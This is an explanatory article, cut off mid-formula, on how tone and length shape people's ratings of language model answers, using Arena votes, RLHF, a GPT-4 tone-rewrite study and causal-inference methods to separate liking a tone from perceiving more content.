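# Tone, perceived content and human preference ratings of language model answers

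## How tone can enter a rating of a model's answer

Language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a prompt. Many questions have no answer key, so developers and researchers ask people to judge the models' answers, and they use the judgements to rank models and train new ones. Readers judge the facts in an answer together with its wording and tone, which may sway their judgement. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to find out how much tone affects these judgements, and whether it does so by changing what readers think an answer contains.

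### What a rater sees and does

In a *pairwise rating*, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a popular public site for this. According to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types in a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site names the models only after the vote. Voters may also call a tie or reject both answers, as the site explained under an earlier name, LMArena. Under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast with the names in view does not count towards the rankings, so a model's reputation cannot help it there, but its manner of writing still can.

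Companies also pay people to make such choices, often on a finer scale. NVIDIA describes a format with five options, from "strongly prefer A" through a tie to "strongly prefer B", plus buttons for marking both answers as bad or skipping the pair. Some early work used eight levels, which rules out ties because an even scale has no midpoint. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers reduced these eight levels to a record of which answer won before training.

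In a *single-answer rating*, the person gives one answer a score, typically from 1 to 5, or a thumbs up or down. The person may rate overall quality or separate attributes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a collection of 10,000 prompts with two answers each, where raters scored every answer on five attributes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) mixed formats in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, showing raters two answers at a time but asking for a separate score for each.

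Lambert notes that winning a pairwise comparison only means an answer was better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. A score from 1 to 5 is meant to rate an answer by itself, but the scale is coarse, and a rater can give two answers a 3 and still prefer one of them. Tone can affect either kind of rating. It may have more influence when paired answers agree in substance, because the rater has little else to decide on. Lambert reproduces an example in which ChatGPT offered him two answers very close in content.

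Arena turns its votes into a score for each model and publishes the ranking. Developers also use ratings, less visibly, to train models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they collect people's judgements, train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people would prefer, and then adjust the language model until the reward model scores its answers highly. Developers can also use single-answer ratings in this process, for instance by pairing a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one and treating the pair as a vote. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the procedure assumes that each rater has a preference about the answers and that the task captures it.

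Feedback collected to rank models can also be used to train them, so whatever sways voters can end up in the next model. Arena passes some of its visitors' feedback to developers, according to its *How It Works*. Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels, and under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* they receive the results and the conversations. In October 2026 Arena described a training method for image generators that used five million of its own pairwise votes.

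### One answer in two tones

Suppose someone asks why the leaves of a basil plant have turned yellow. A model could reply:

> Yellow lower leaves on basil often mean too much water. Let the top two centimetres of soil dry out before watering again, and check that the pot drains.

Or it could reply:

> Oh no, poor basil! Yellow lower leaves often mean too much water. Let the top two centimetres of soil dry out before you water it again, and do check that the pot drains.

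The *content* of a text is the claims, facts and instructions it states, including how certain it says they are. Both replies contain two instructions and one claim about the cause, hedged with "often". *Style* is how a text expresses its content, including tone, length, layout and word choice. *Tone* is the part of style that conveys attitude, such as formality, warmth, humor or confidence. The second reply is warmer but also five words longer, so even this small rewrite changed more than tone.

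*Perceived content* is what readers believe a text contains. Researchers measure it by asking readers how informative or detailed the text is. If readers call the warm reply more detailed than the plain one, its perceived content is higher even though the two replies have the same content.

Researchers define style, content and tone in different ways. Work on text style transfer, which uses computers to rewrite text in another style, usually starts from a similar division between style and content. The overview *Text Style Transfer* (2024) defines style as the manner of expressing a meaning, and content as the subject matter. But the survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) found no settled definition of style in the field, and it treats the independence of style and content as an assumption that can fail. The word "tone" is used just as loosely. *Impact of Tone-Aware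 Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Okoso, Koide and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the expressiveness or style of language in general, including word choice and grammar, which is broader than attitude alone.

Tone is hardest to separate from content when a writer tries to make an answer sound confident. Using brisk, direct sentences while keeping every hedge changes only the tone. Cutting "often" from "yellow leaves often mean too much water" also changes the content, because it makes the claim stronger. Many rewrites in a "confident tone" probably change both tone and content.

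### Three routes to a higher rating

If a developer rewrites a model's answers in a warmer tone and the ratings go up, the increase can come about in any of three ways, or in several at once.

The rewrite may have changed the content. A warm version of the basil answer could easily end with "It will soon perk up", which sounds merely friendly but is a forecast that the plain version did not make. An accidental change like this is called *content drift*. Drift can also remove content, as when a chatty version leaves out the advice about drainage. *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) distinguishes two forms of the problem. In "content entanglement", a change of style adds or removes details. Rewriting expert prose in lay language does this because technical details are hard to carry over. In "meaning entanglement", most of the details survive but the meaning shifts,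 as when someone rewrites a negative review as a positive one. A rater who responds to either kind of change is responding to a real difference in the text.

Tone may also make readers perceive more content in an answer when the content is the same. Okoso and colleagues touch on this possibility in an appendix, where tone changed how detailed readers found a text. Length may have a similar effect. Lambert remarks that longer answers can feel more thorough or more trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. A rater influenced in this way mistakenly believes that they preferred an answer for its substance.

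The last possibility is that readers understand both answers correctly and like the tone of one more. Some may see that both basil answers give the same advice and choose the warm one because it is nicer to read. Others will find "poor basil" irritating and choose the other answer.

A single vote does not show which of these routes led to it. Suppose three people prefer the warm answer with the extra sentence, "It will soon perk up", to the plain one. The first was worried about the plant and valued the forecast. The second skimmed past the forecast but came away thinking that the warm answer had explained more about watering. The third noticed that the watering advice was identical and did not care about the forecast, but enjoyed the sympathy. The site stores all three votes as identical wins for the warm answer.

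More votes do not solve this. Careless clicks tend to cancel out over thousands of votes, but these reasons all push votes in the same direction. If 600 of 1,000 voters choose the warm answer, any mixture of the three could explain the total. Their effects can also offset each other, as when a rewrite loses a useful instruction but still wins more votes because it is more charming. A score from 1 to 5 has the same weakness. Hosking and colleagues object to single overall scores because these hide the trade-offs that the rater made. They add that raters look for shortcuts, and that fluency is easier to judge than factual accuracy.

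Asking raters what they meant helps only in part. Many rating tasks ask which answer is more "helpful", and Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one person may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. A rater who wants support has good reason to prefer the warm basil answer, while one who wants information has reason to prefer it only if it seems to contain more information. Checking that each rater votes the same way every time wouldn't help either, because both could be consistent while using different meanings of "helpful".

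A preference vote alone cannot separate the routes by which tone can enter a rating. Someone also has to compare the two answers claim by claim to see whether the content changed. If it did not, readers have to report how much detail they found in each answer as well as which one they preferred.

### When style is a confound

A *style confound* is a feature of style that moves a rating meant to measure something else, such as accuracy. Whether a feature counts as a confound depends on the purpose of the rating. If a gardening charity wants to know which model gives correct advice about plants, the votes that the warm basil answer wins through its warmth are noise. A company that wants to know which model people enjoy using should count the same votes, because warmth is part of what it wants to measure. Specialists in testing make this point about all measurement. According to the textbook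 chapter *Validity*, validity belongs to an interpretation and use of scores and not to the measure alone, so one set of scores can serve one purpose well and another badly.

Researchers who study model answers have treated style both as a possible confounder and as a legitimate part of what users want. *MedArena* (2026), in which clinicians compare models, aims to analyze the quality of the information, so it treats length, headings, lists, bold type and the presence of citations as possible confounders. Citations, however, are content by the definition above, because they state where a claim comes from. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) instead treats length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth as things on which users legitimately differ and includes them in profiles of what each user wants, so a reward model that ignored warmth would do badly by that standard.

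Arena's voters say only which answer they prefer, so the people who run it face the question in its most general form. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine a model A that is accurate but terse and a model B that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. They decline to give a single answer about which is better, and they concede that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

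Lambert makes the strongest case for leaving style in the ratings. He argues that people who dismiss RLHF as "just style transfer" overlook how much readers value style; a retelling of known material can become a bestseller because of how it is told. If training makes a model more fun to use, its users have gained something. That seems right for liking, but it is much less convincing for perceived content. Readers who choose an answer because they wrongly think it tells them more don't get what they chose it for, yet they would still report being satisfied in a survey. So even where warmth is a fair part of the result, it matters whether readers enjoyed the tone or were misled by it.

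### The halo effect

One possible explanation of why tone would change perceived content is the *halo effect*, usually defined as the influence of an overall evaluation of a person on evaluations of that person's individual attributes. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, object that this definition covers two quite different things. In the weak version, people who like someone assume that the traits they have not seen are good too, and interpret ambiguous traits more favourably. In the strong version, the overall impression alters people's judgements even of traits they can observe and could assess independently, such as a person's looks.

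Their account concerns people, but it applies fairly easily to texts. Most readers of the basil answer cannot check whether overwatering is the likely cause, so if the warm tone makes them think the answer is more accurate, they are using the tone to fill in something they don't know. They can check the amount of detail, though, because both answers are on the screen and the instructions can be counted. A reader who has read both carefully and still finds the warm one more detailed would be showing the strong version. A reader who skimmed is closer to the weak version, because they never really took in how much detail there was.

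The idea is older than the term's use in this field. In 1907 Wells, in *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit*, had graders rank ten American authors for general merit and for ten separate qualities, among them charm, clearness and finish. He noted that graders tended to let an author's general standing influence the grade for a particular quality, and he expected this most where the quality was ill-defined in the grader's mind. "Informative" and "detailed" are hardly better defined than "charm". Hosking and colleagues suspect that people who check model answers for specific errors do something similar, deciding early on that an answer is bad and then expecting to find mistakes in it. If so, asking raters to score several attributes instead of giving one overall score does not guarantee that the scores are independent judgements.

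A general impression is sometimes a good guide to the particulars, though, so a halo is not always an error. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, which concerns a type of selection interview, distinguishes a valid part of the effect from an invalid one. Writers who are careful about tone may also be careful about facts. Explanations other than the halo effect are possible too. For example, a friendly opening might make people read more attentively and so take in more of the answer.

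A correlation between an answer's tone and ratings of its content cannot establish that tone affects those ratings. Nisbett and Wilson point out that ratings of different traits tend to rise and fall together, and that this could happen because the traits themselves go together. If people rate warm answers as more detailed across a large collection of model answers, the warm answers may actually contain more detail. To show that tone is responsible, an experimenter has to change the tone and keep the content the same.

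## A study in which tone changed how much detail readers saw

Okoso and colleagues tried to do this in 2024 with texts for a recommender system, software that suggests items such as films or hotels. These systems often show a short text that says why an item is worth a look. The study varied the wording of these texts, which earlier researchers had mostly kept uniform while varying the reasons given or the format.

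The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to invent 15 films, 15 hotels and 15 home products, such as toasters and digital cameras. Because the items were fictional, nobody could already have an opinion of them. GPT-4 wrote ten descriptions of each item, five from the seller's point of view and five in the style of a customer review. It then rewrote the descriptions in six tones: neutral, attractive, humorous, romantic, formal and simple. "Simple" meant simple enough for a ten-year-old. This concerns vocabulary more than attitude, so it is a style rather than a tone in the narrow sense.

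### Ten questions about each pair

The researchers recruited 300 people for each kind of item through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They dropped anyone who failed an attention test or finished the half-hour task in under 15 minutes. That left 151 participants for films, 170 for hotels and 149 for products, about half of those recruited.

Each participant judged 15 pairs of descriptions, one for every combination of two tones. Both descriptions in a pair came from the same original. For each pair, the participant answered ten questions on a seven-point scale from "A is better" through "neither" to "B is better". Some questions were about the text, such as which description was more convincing or aroused more interest in the item. Others were about the system behind it, such as which description showed that the system was honest or had the expertise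 to understand the reader's needs. The "satisfaction" question asked only which description the participant thought was better, so it is close to a vote on Arena.

To analyze the answers, the researchers gave each tone a "utility", a number for how well it does on a given question. They assumed that the answer to a pair depends on the difference between the two tones' utilities:

> logit P(S ≤ j) = γ_j − (u_A − u_B)

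Here S is the participant's score, from −3 to +3, with higher scores favouring description A. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that the score is no higher than j, and γ_j is the threshold for that point. The neutral tone has a utility of zero, so every other tone's coefficient measures its utility relative to neutral. A coefficient of 0.36, for instance, multiplies the odds of a score above any given point by about 1.4. The model also lets each utility vary with age, gender and personality, and the coefficients below are for an average participant.

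Tone affected answers to more questions for hotels than for films or products. Five tones and ten questions give 50 coefficients for each kind of item, and for hotels 20 were significantly above zero after a correction for the number of tests. The formal tone scored significantly higher than the neutral one on eight questions, the attractive and romantic tones did so on six each, and the humorous and simple tones did so on none. The largest coefficient was 0.55, for the romantic tone on whether the system keeps the reader's interests in mind, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7. Only one coefficient was significant for films (the attractive tone, on whether the text helps readers judge how well the film matches their interests) and only four for products.

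These counts make hotels and films look more different than the coefficients do. On satisfaction, for example, the attractive tone's coefficient was 0.38 for films and 0.23 for hotels, and neither was significant. The two differ most on the formal tone, whose coefficients run from 0.10 to 0.52 for hotels but only from 0.01 to 0.22 for films. The researchers fitted a separate model for each kind of item and did not test whether the coefficients differed between them. So there is good evidence that tone affected judgements of hotel descriptions, but weaker evidence that it affected them more than judgements of film descriptions. The researchers had expected tone to matter more for entertainment, because people lose little by choosing a bad film. They suggest that the result was the opposite because people choosing a hotel want a sense of its mood, while people choosing a film check whether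 the story suits them. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the data.

People can also react differently to a tone whose average effect is near zero. Among participants who judged films, the more extroverted responded more favourably to the attractive, humorous and formal tones on several questions. In product descriptions, older participants liked the romantic tone less than younger ones did. A longer version of the paper, published in 2025, adds a second study in which 103 people used a simple personalized recommender with real hotel data. Okoso and colleagues again conclude from the two studies that the effects of tone depend on the kind of item and on the reader's age and personality.

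Tone also affected answers to questions that the researchers had expected to depend only on information. One such question was whether a description showed that the system had the expertise to understand the reader. Descriptions with the same facts should tie on this question, but for hotels the attractive tone beat the neutral one with a coefficient of 0.40. Either tone influenced a judgement that should have depended only on the facts, or the descriptions contained different facts.

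### Comparing the rewrites with the originals

The researchers had assumed that rewriting did not change the content, and in an appendix they checked whether readers agreed. They recruited another 100 people for each kind of item. After they removed those who failed an attention test, 139 remained: 50 for films, 46 for hotels and 43 for products. Each person saw 12 pairs of descriptions, two for each tone. In every pair, description A was the original and description B was a rewrite.

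Participants answered two questions about each pair. The first asked whether the descriptions contained the same information despite differences in style, on a scale from 1 ("exactly the same") to 5 ("completely different"). The second asked how detailed description B was compared with description A, on a five-point scale where zero meant a similar level of detail and positive numbers meant that the rewrite had more. The first three columns of this table give the published averages across all item types. The last two are calculated from those averages by subtraction and division.

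| Tone of the rewrite | Difference in information (1 to 5) | Detail compared with the original | Detail minus the neutral score | Same gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.77 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Attractive | 2.76 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Humorous | 2.83 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Romantic | 2.83 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Formal | 2.78 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Simple | 2.66 | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.11 |

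An analysis of variance compares the spread between the tones' average ratings with the spread of individual ratings within each tone. The resulting number, F, tends to be near 1 if the tones do not really differ. For the question about information, F was 1.35 (p=0.25), so the differences between tones could easily be chance. For the question about detail, F was 7.82. The paper gives "p<0.5" for this result, which would not be evidence of a difference, but it is almost certainly a misprint for p<0.05, the threshold the researchers had set. The published averages and standard deviations, with 278 ratings per tone, give an F of about 7.7, for which the p-value is far below 0.001. That calculation treats all 1,668 ratings as independent, though each person supplied 12 of them, so the exact p-value means little, but the differences in the detail ratings are still unlikely to be chance.

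Okoso and colleagues conclude that emotional tones made descriptions seem more detailed, but the scores for those tones also reflect any effect of rewriting itself. Even the neutral rewrites scored 0.20, although GPT-4 had instructions to stick to facts and avoid emotional language and personal opinions, which should, if anything, make a text seem less detailed. Position may explain part of this, since the original always came first and some people may favour the second text they read or assume it is the improved one. GPT-4 may also have expanded or tidied the text whatever the tone. The design cannot separate these influences, but they should affect all six tones about equally, so subtracting the neutral score should remove most of them.

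About two thirds of the romantic tone's score remains after the subtraction, but less than half of the formal tone's. The researchers don't report tests comparing individual tones. A rough calculation from their figures gives a standard error of about 0.1 for each difference, so the attractive, humorous and romantic tones score clearly above neutral, while the formal and simple tones could score the same as neutral.

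A gap of 0.3 standard deviations is small by the usual standards of psychology. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of a romantic text would be higher than a random rating of a neutral text about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if tone made no difference.

The neutral rewrites are also an imperfect baseline. Half of the original descriptions imitated customer reviews, and rewriting a review without personal opinions may mean leaving out much of what it said. That lost content could explain some of the gap between the romantic and neutral texts.

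### Did the content really stay the same?

The extra detail that readers saw may have been real, because the scores for information do not show that the texts contained the same information. The averages lie between 2 ("very minor differences") and 3 (mostly the same, "but with some differences"), and all are closer to 3. The standard deviations are close to 1, which is only possible if some participants answered 4 or 5, meaning significant differences or worse. The lack of a difference between tones shows only that readers found all the rewrites about equally different from their originals.

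Content drift could easily produce this pattern, because the first question measures how much two texts differ, not which one contains more information. Suppose a romantic rewrite adds two claims and a simple rewrite drops two. Readers could reasonably give both a 3 for information, then rate the romantic rewrite as more detailed than its original and the simple rewrite as less detailed. The tones would tie on the first question and differ on the second, as they did in the study, without tone having misled any reader.

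The check also had no pairs with a known answer. A few pairs of identical texts would have shown how participants score "the same" on this scale, and whether they call the second text more detailed when nothing has changed. A few pairs with a single added fact would have shown whether participants notice a real difference. These controls matter here because 161 of the 300 recruits failed the attention test, and some who passed may also have answered carelessly. Careless answers to the first question would tend to centre on 3 whatever the tone, making the tones look alike.

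The instructions given to GPT-4 make it quite likely that the content changed along with the tone. The prompt named the tone, listed its characteristics and set a limit of 150 words, but did not say that the content had to stay the same. Several of the characteristics practically require new material. The attractive tone called for storytelling techniques, the humorous one for exaggerations and unexpected twists, and the simple one for explanations of unfamiliar terms. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025), a later experiment on decisions, used a prompt that told the model to leave content and meaning unchanged and to write about 50 words. Newer models can also alter claims when they rewrite, but how much depends on the request. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT versions added unsupported qualifications to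 researchers' paragraphs when asked to make them hold up under peer review, but not when asked only to polish them.

The paper prints every version of one sentence from a hotel description. The original says that each room is a private villa, tastefully decorated to suit the surrounding nature, and that the stay is ultra-luxurious and unlike any other. The romantic version calls the stay "steeped in luxury and romance", which adds a vague new claim about romance. The attractive version adds an invitation to discover the place's "seclusion and class" and a "highlight" about its unparalleled privacy. The humorous version changes the facts slightly by describing each room as "more like a private villa", which suggests that the rooms aren't villas.

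The humorous version also says that the hotel makes Buckingham Palace "look like a budget motel". Nobody would take this literally, and it adds little to the original, which already said that the hotel is very luxurious. Whether it counts as added content depends on what one allows as part of the change in tone. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, argue that a measure of whether a rewrite kept its content has to take the intended change of style into account. GPT-4's instructions asked for exaggeration, so by that standard the comparison with the palace is part of the humour. The line about privacy is harder to treat as part of the change in tone, because a text can be attractive without it. A participant who had to say which text was more detailed had no such rule, and might well have counted the comparison as a detail.

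The versions also differ in length. The original sentence has 23 words. The attractive version has 36, the romantic 31, the humorous 27, the formal 23, the simple 21 and the neutral 20. The three tones that readers found most detailed have the longest versions. One sentence cannot represent hundreds of rewritten descriptions, but the only control on length was a limit of 150 words, so the emotional rewrites could easily have been longer throughout. If so, the study may have measured an effect of the extra length that came with the tone.

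The researchers' interpretation is still partly defensible. Most of what GPT-4 added to the hotel sentence is ornament, and a traveller learns nothing about the room from reading that a stay is "steeped in luxury and romance". Readers who took such phrases for detail overestimated how much they had learned. That would be a real effect on perceived content, even though it came from extra words rather than from tone alone. But "level of detail" is vague, and some participants may have taken it to mean vividness. They could have rated the romantic text as more detailed without believing that it contained more information.

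The appendix therefore shows that readers rated emotional rewrites as somewhat more detailed than neutral ones. The printed example suggests that some of this difference was probably in the texts themselves, but the appendix doesn't show how much. In the main paper, Okoso and colleagues acknowledge that tone is difficult to separate completely from content and that perceived differences in content may have influenced their results. They should have added that real differences may have influenced them too.

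### More detail did not always mean a better rating

If readers preferred whichever description seemed more detailed, the tones that scored highest for detail should also have scored highest for satisfaction. This table compares the two scores, both relative to the neutral tone. An asterisk marks statistically significant satisfaction coefficients.

| Tone | Perceived detail | Satisfaction, hotels | Satisfaction, films | Satisfaction, products |
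|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.42* |
| Humorous | 0.27 | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| Romantic | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Formal | 0.14 | 0.36* | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Simple | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.16 | −0.10 |

The scales differ, so only the order and sign of the figures can be compared. For hotels, the formal tone did best on satisfaction, although three other tones seemed more detailed. The humorous tone seemed more detailed than the formal one but did worse on satisfaction for all three kinds of item, with a negative coefficient each time. None of those coefficients is significant alone, and the detail scores combine hotels with films and products, so the comparison is rough. Even so, perceived detail alone is a poor guide to which description people will prefer.

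Humour also did badly in a later study by another group. Vredenborg, Bentvelzen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Tone Matter?*, adapted this procedure to explanations of public transport routes and told the model to keep the facts. Each of 150 people saw explanations in only one tone. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction averaged 4.24 for the humorous tone and between 5.26 and 5.31 for the neutral, authoritative and empathic ones. The researchers had first checked with 32 other people that readers recognized the tones, but they assumed that the content was the same. Participants were imagining a disrupted journey, when jokes are less welcome, so humour may lower satisfaction less in a hotel or film description.

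Perceived detail may still contribute to preference. The attractive and romantic tones have positive figures in every column, and the simple tone has negative ones. Readers might have liked the apparent detail of the humorous texts but disliked the jokes more than they liked the detail. The formal tone could have gained little from apparent detail and a lot from sounding professional, which the researchers suggest people want from a hotel or a product.

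To find out how much of tone's effect on preference passes through perceived detail, researchers would need a mediation analysis. Okoso and colleagues did not run one, and their data would not allow it. One group of people compared two rewrites and said which they preferred, while a different group compared a rewrite with its original and said how detailed it was. The published detail scores also combine all the items, so they cannot show whether perceived detail changed most for hotels, where tone had the widest effect on the ratings.

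Asking the same people both questions would make a mediation analysis possible, but the result would still be hard to interpret. Readers might call the romantic description more detailed because they like it, as the halo effect predicts. Preference and perceived detail would then rise together even if detail did not influence the choice.

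## When content can be held fixed while tone changes

GPT-4 probably changed some facts in the hotel descriptions along with their tone. This is easier to avoid for some tones than for others, and researchers first have to decide what must stay the same.

### What a rewrite measures

Write R(c, s) for the average rating that readers would give an answer with content c in style s. Let s₀ be a neutral style and s₁ a warm one. The effect of the style at the same content is

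> τ = R(c, s₁) − R(c, s₀)

Now suppose a language model makes the neutral answer warmer. It returns a text in style s₁ with content c′, which may differ from c. The difference between the two ratings is

> R(c′, s₁) − R(c, s₀) = τ + [R(c′, s₁) − R(c, s₁)]

The bracketed term is the effect of content drift. It is zero if c′ equals c or if the change makes no difference to readers, positive if the rewrite added something they value, and negative if it dropped something they wanted. An experimenter can measure both ratings on the left but not R(c, s₁), because nobody wrote the corresponding text.

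The equation also works for pairwise ratings if R is a score whose differences predict the votes, like the utilities in the hotel study. If the warm answer is also longer, τ is the combined effect of warmth and length. To isolate the effect of tone, an experimenter has to match the answers' length and layout too.

### One health answer in four versions

Suppose someone with irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) asks whether peppermint oil would help. A neutral answer could make four claims, counting the advice at the end as one:

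> Peppermint oil capsules may reduce abdominal pain in IBS. Most trials lasted 12 weeks or less. Some people get heartburn from the capsules. You should see a doctor first if you have blood in your stool or unexplained weight loss.

A warm version:

> I'm sorry, that sounds painful. Peppermint oil capsules may reduce abdominal pain in IBS. Most trials lasted 12 weeks or less. Some people get heartburn from the capsules. Please do see a doctor first if you have blood in your stool or unexplained weight loss.

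A confident version:

> Peppermint oil capsules reduce abdominal pain in IBS. Trials of up to 12 weeks prove it. Some people get heartburn from the capsules. See a doctor first if you have blood in your stool or unexplained weight loss.

A simple version:

> Peppermint oil pills may help with tummy pain from IBS, a gut problem. Most of the tests were short. Some people get heartburn from the pills. It's best to see a doctor first if there is blood in your poo or you are losing weight.

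| Claim in the neutral answer (38 words) | Warm (45 words) | Confident (38 words) | Simple (42 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capsules may reduce abdominal pain | Kept | Changed: now certain | Kept |
| Most trials lasted 12 weeks or less | Kept | Changed: a limitation became proof | Changed: no figure |
| Some people get heartburn | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| See a doctor first about blood in the stool or unexplained weight loss | Kept | Kept | Changed: now covers people on a diet |
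| New claims | None about health | Trials prove the effect | IBS is a gut problem |

The warm version keeps all four claims, and its seven extra words only express sympathy.

The confident version has exactly as many words as the neutral one but makes a different claim. "May reduce" allows that the capsules might not work, so a large, careful trial that found no benefit would contradict "reduce" but not "may reduce". Removing "may" changes the content, just as cutting "often" would in the basil answer.

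Brisk sentences that keep "may" would avoid this, but they would sound much less confident, because hedges are one of the main ways writers show how sure they are. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) told a model to vary the confidence of research papers without changing the strength of their claims, but their sample rewrite changes "also differ" to "invariably differ". Using existing texts instead of rewrites has the same problem. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) notes that stronger results justify stronger claims, so a count of bold words in a paper partly measures the strength of its findings.

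Simplification causes a different problem. A more careful writer could have avoided both changes to the claims in the simple version, since "12 weeks" is already simple and "losing weight without trying" is plain English for "unexplained weight loss". But the writer would still have to either explain "IBS", which adds a claim, or leave it unexplained, which makes the answer less simple. In a technical answer, the writer faces that choice many times, so simplification often cannot change style alone either.

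### Stated content and perceived content

The table compares what the four versions state, which anyone with the texts can check. Holding perceived content fixed too, for instance by keeping only pairs that readers rate as equally detailed, would discard the pairs in which tone changed perceived detail. Controlling for perceived detail in the analysis would cause much the same problem. Either approach would measure roughly the effect of liking the tone, which is reasonable to measure but leaves out the readers whom tone misled.

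Political scientists have studied a closely related problem in surveys that describe an imaginary situation and vary one detail. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions *information equivalent* if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything in the background:

> Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every reader i

Z is the version the reader sees, and Bᵢ(Z) is what reader i then believes about the background. In their main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers asked about ten background features, including the country's region, wealth, religion and oil reserves. In the basic version, which gave none of this information, the two groups' beliefs differed on all ten. People who read about a democracy were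 more likely to imagine a rich, mostly Christian country allied with the United States. If they were also less willing to attack it, any of these beliefs could have contributed.

Dafoe and colleagues explain this as ordinary inference. People know that democracies tend to be richer, so they guess that this one is rich. Readers may draw similar inferences from tone. If careful writers usually write formally, a formal health answer is some evidence of a careful writer, so readers have some reason to trust it more.

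Whether an experiment on tone needs information equivalence depends on its question. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish studies of how people react to the content and format of information from studies of the effect of one particular belief when other beliefs stay the same. An experiment on how much tone changes ratings is of the first kind. If the warm answer seems more detailed than a neutral one with the same claims, that is a legitimate result. But a researcher who concludes that readers simply like warmth has to show that tone didn't change their beliefs about the answer's detail, accuracy or authorship. The researcher could check this with questions like those about region and oil, for example by asking readers of the peppermint answers how many side effects the answer named, or how much its author seemed to know.

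The nuclear weapons experiment also tested three ways of making the versions equivalent. Asking people to think about the situation in general terms did not help. Stating some background facts, such as the country's alliances and trade, reduced differences in beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not in other beliefs. The most effective method made the difference between the versions look accidental. In both versions, a gunman shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and the president either died, which led to a military coup, or survived.

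An experimenter could similarly ask raters of model answers to ignore style, or tell them that both answers make the same four claims or that a coin toss decided the tone. Telling them about the coin toss would give them a reason to stop inferring anything about the author from the tone. That is a drawback in a study of ordinary ratings, because voters on Arena get no such explanation and can still make that inference.

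### Text as an experimental treatment

Randomly assigning readers to versions makes the groups of readers comparable, but not the texts. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that experimenters can usually randomize only whole texts, even though they want to know the effects of particular features within them. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer call such a feature a *latent treatment* because an experimenter can change it only by changing the text. They write Z for the feature of interest and B for everything else in the text that affects the response. Comparing average responses to texts with and without Z gives the effect of Z if Z and B are unrelated across the texts, or if B makes no difference to the average response.

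They illustrate the danger with invented figures about campaign advertisements. Negative advertisements lower turnout by either 5 or 11 percentage points, depending on whether they focus on policy. Half of all advertisements focus on policy, so the true average effect is a drop of 8 points. But three quarters of the negative advertisements, and only a third of the others, are of the kind that goes with lower turnout whatever their tone. Comparing the averages therefore gives a drop of 10.7 points, even though viewers saw advertisements at random. An experiment on tone would go wrong in the same way if warm answers more often contained an extra piece of advice.

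Another weakness is that most experimenters write only one text for each condition, so the result applies to one particular pair of texts. Fong and Grimmer found this in 97% of the 29 survey experiments with text treatments that they reviewed from two leading political science journals. They recommend writing many texts for each condition. To test whether reminders of past American commitments increase support for protesters in Hong Kong, they used 100 versions of the reminder and varied the other arguments around it. The reminder raised support by 5.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 2.7 points when they repeated the experiment. Many of the texts also mentioned dates around 1990, which might affect readers for other reasons. Because the dates varied across texts, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for them without a new experiment, and the estimates fell only to 4.7 and 2.5 points.

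For research on tone, this suggests using many questions and several warm rewrites of each answer, so that accidental slips in single rewrites tend to average out. Adding rewrites doesn't remove a change in content that always comes with the tone, as when every confident rewrite drops "may". Fong and Grimmer require that every combination of other features occur both with and without the treatment, and confident answers may not meet that requirement. They suggest either measuring the additional feature and adjusting for it or making it part of the treatment. An experimenter could accurately call the treatment "confident wording, including stronger claims", but the experiment would no longer be about tone.

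A better experiment would vary tone and certainty separately. It could use "may reduce" and "reduce" versions of the peppermint answer, each in a hesitant and a brisk delivery. Comparing deliveries with the same verb would measure the effect of tone, and comparing verbs in the same delivery would measure the effect of certainty. This works only if all four combinations sound natural. Readers would probably react to the oddness of a sentence like "Without a doubt, the capsules may reduce pain."

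Fong and Grimmer also warn against adjusting for features that result from the treatment. Their example is the tone of a negative advertisement, which they treat as part of its negativity. By the same reasoning, "I'm sorry, that sounds painful" is part of what makes the peppermint answer warm, so adjusting for the extra words would remove some of the warmth.

Researchers who work with existing texts cannot write matching versions and have to correct for the differences statistically. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, separate a feature's *natural effect*, which includes everything that usually comes with it, from its *isolated effect*. Humour in film scripts often comes with optimism, for instance, so its natural effect includes some of the effect of optimism. The isolated effect is

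> τ* = E[Y(1, r) − Y(0, r)]

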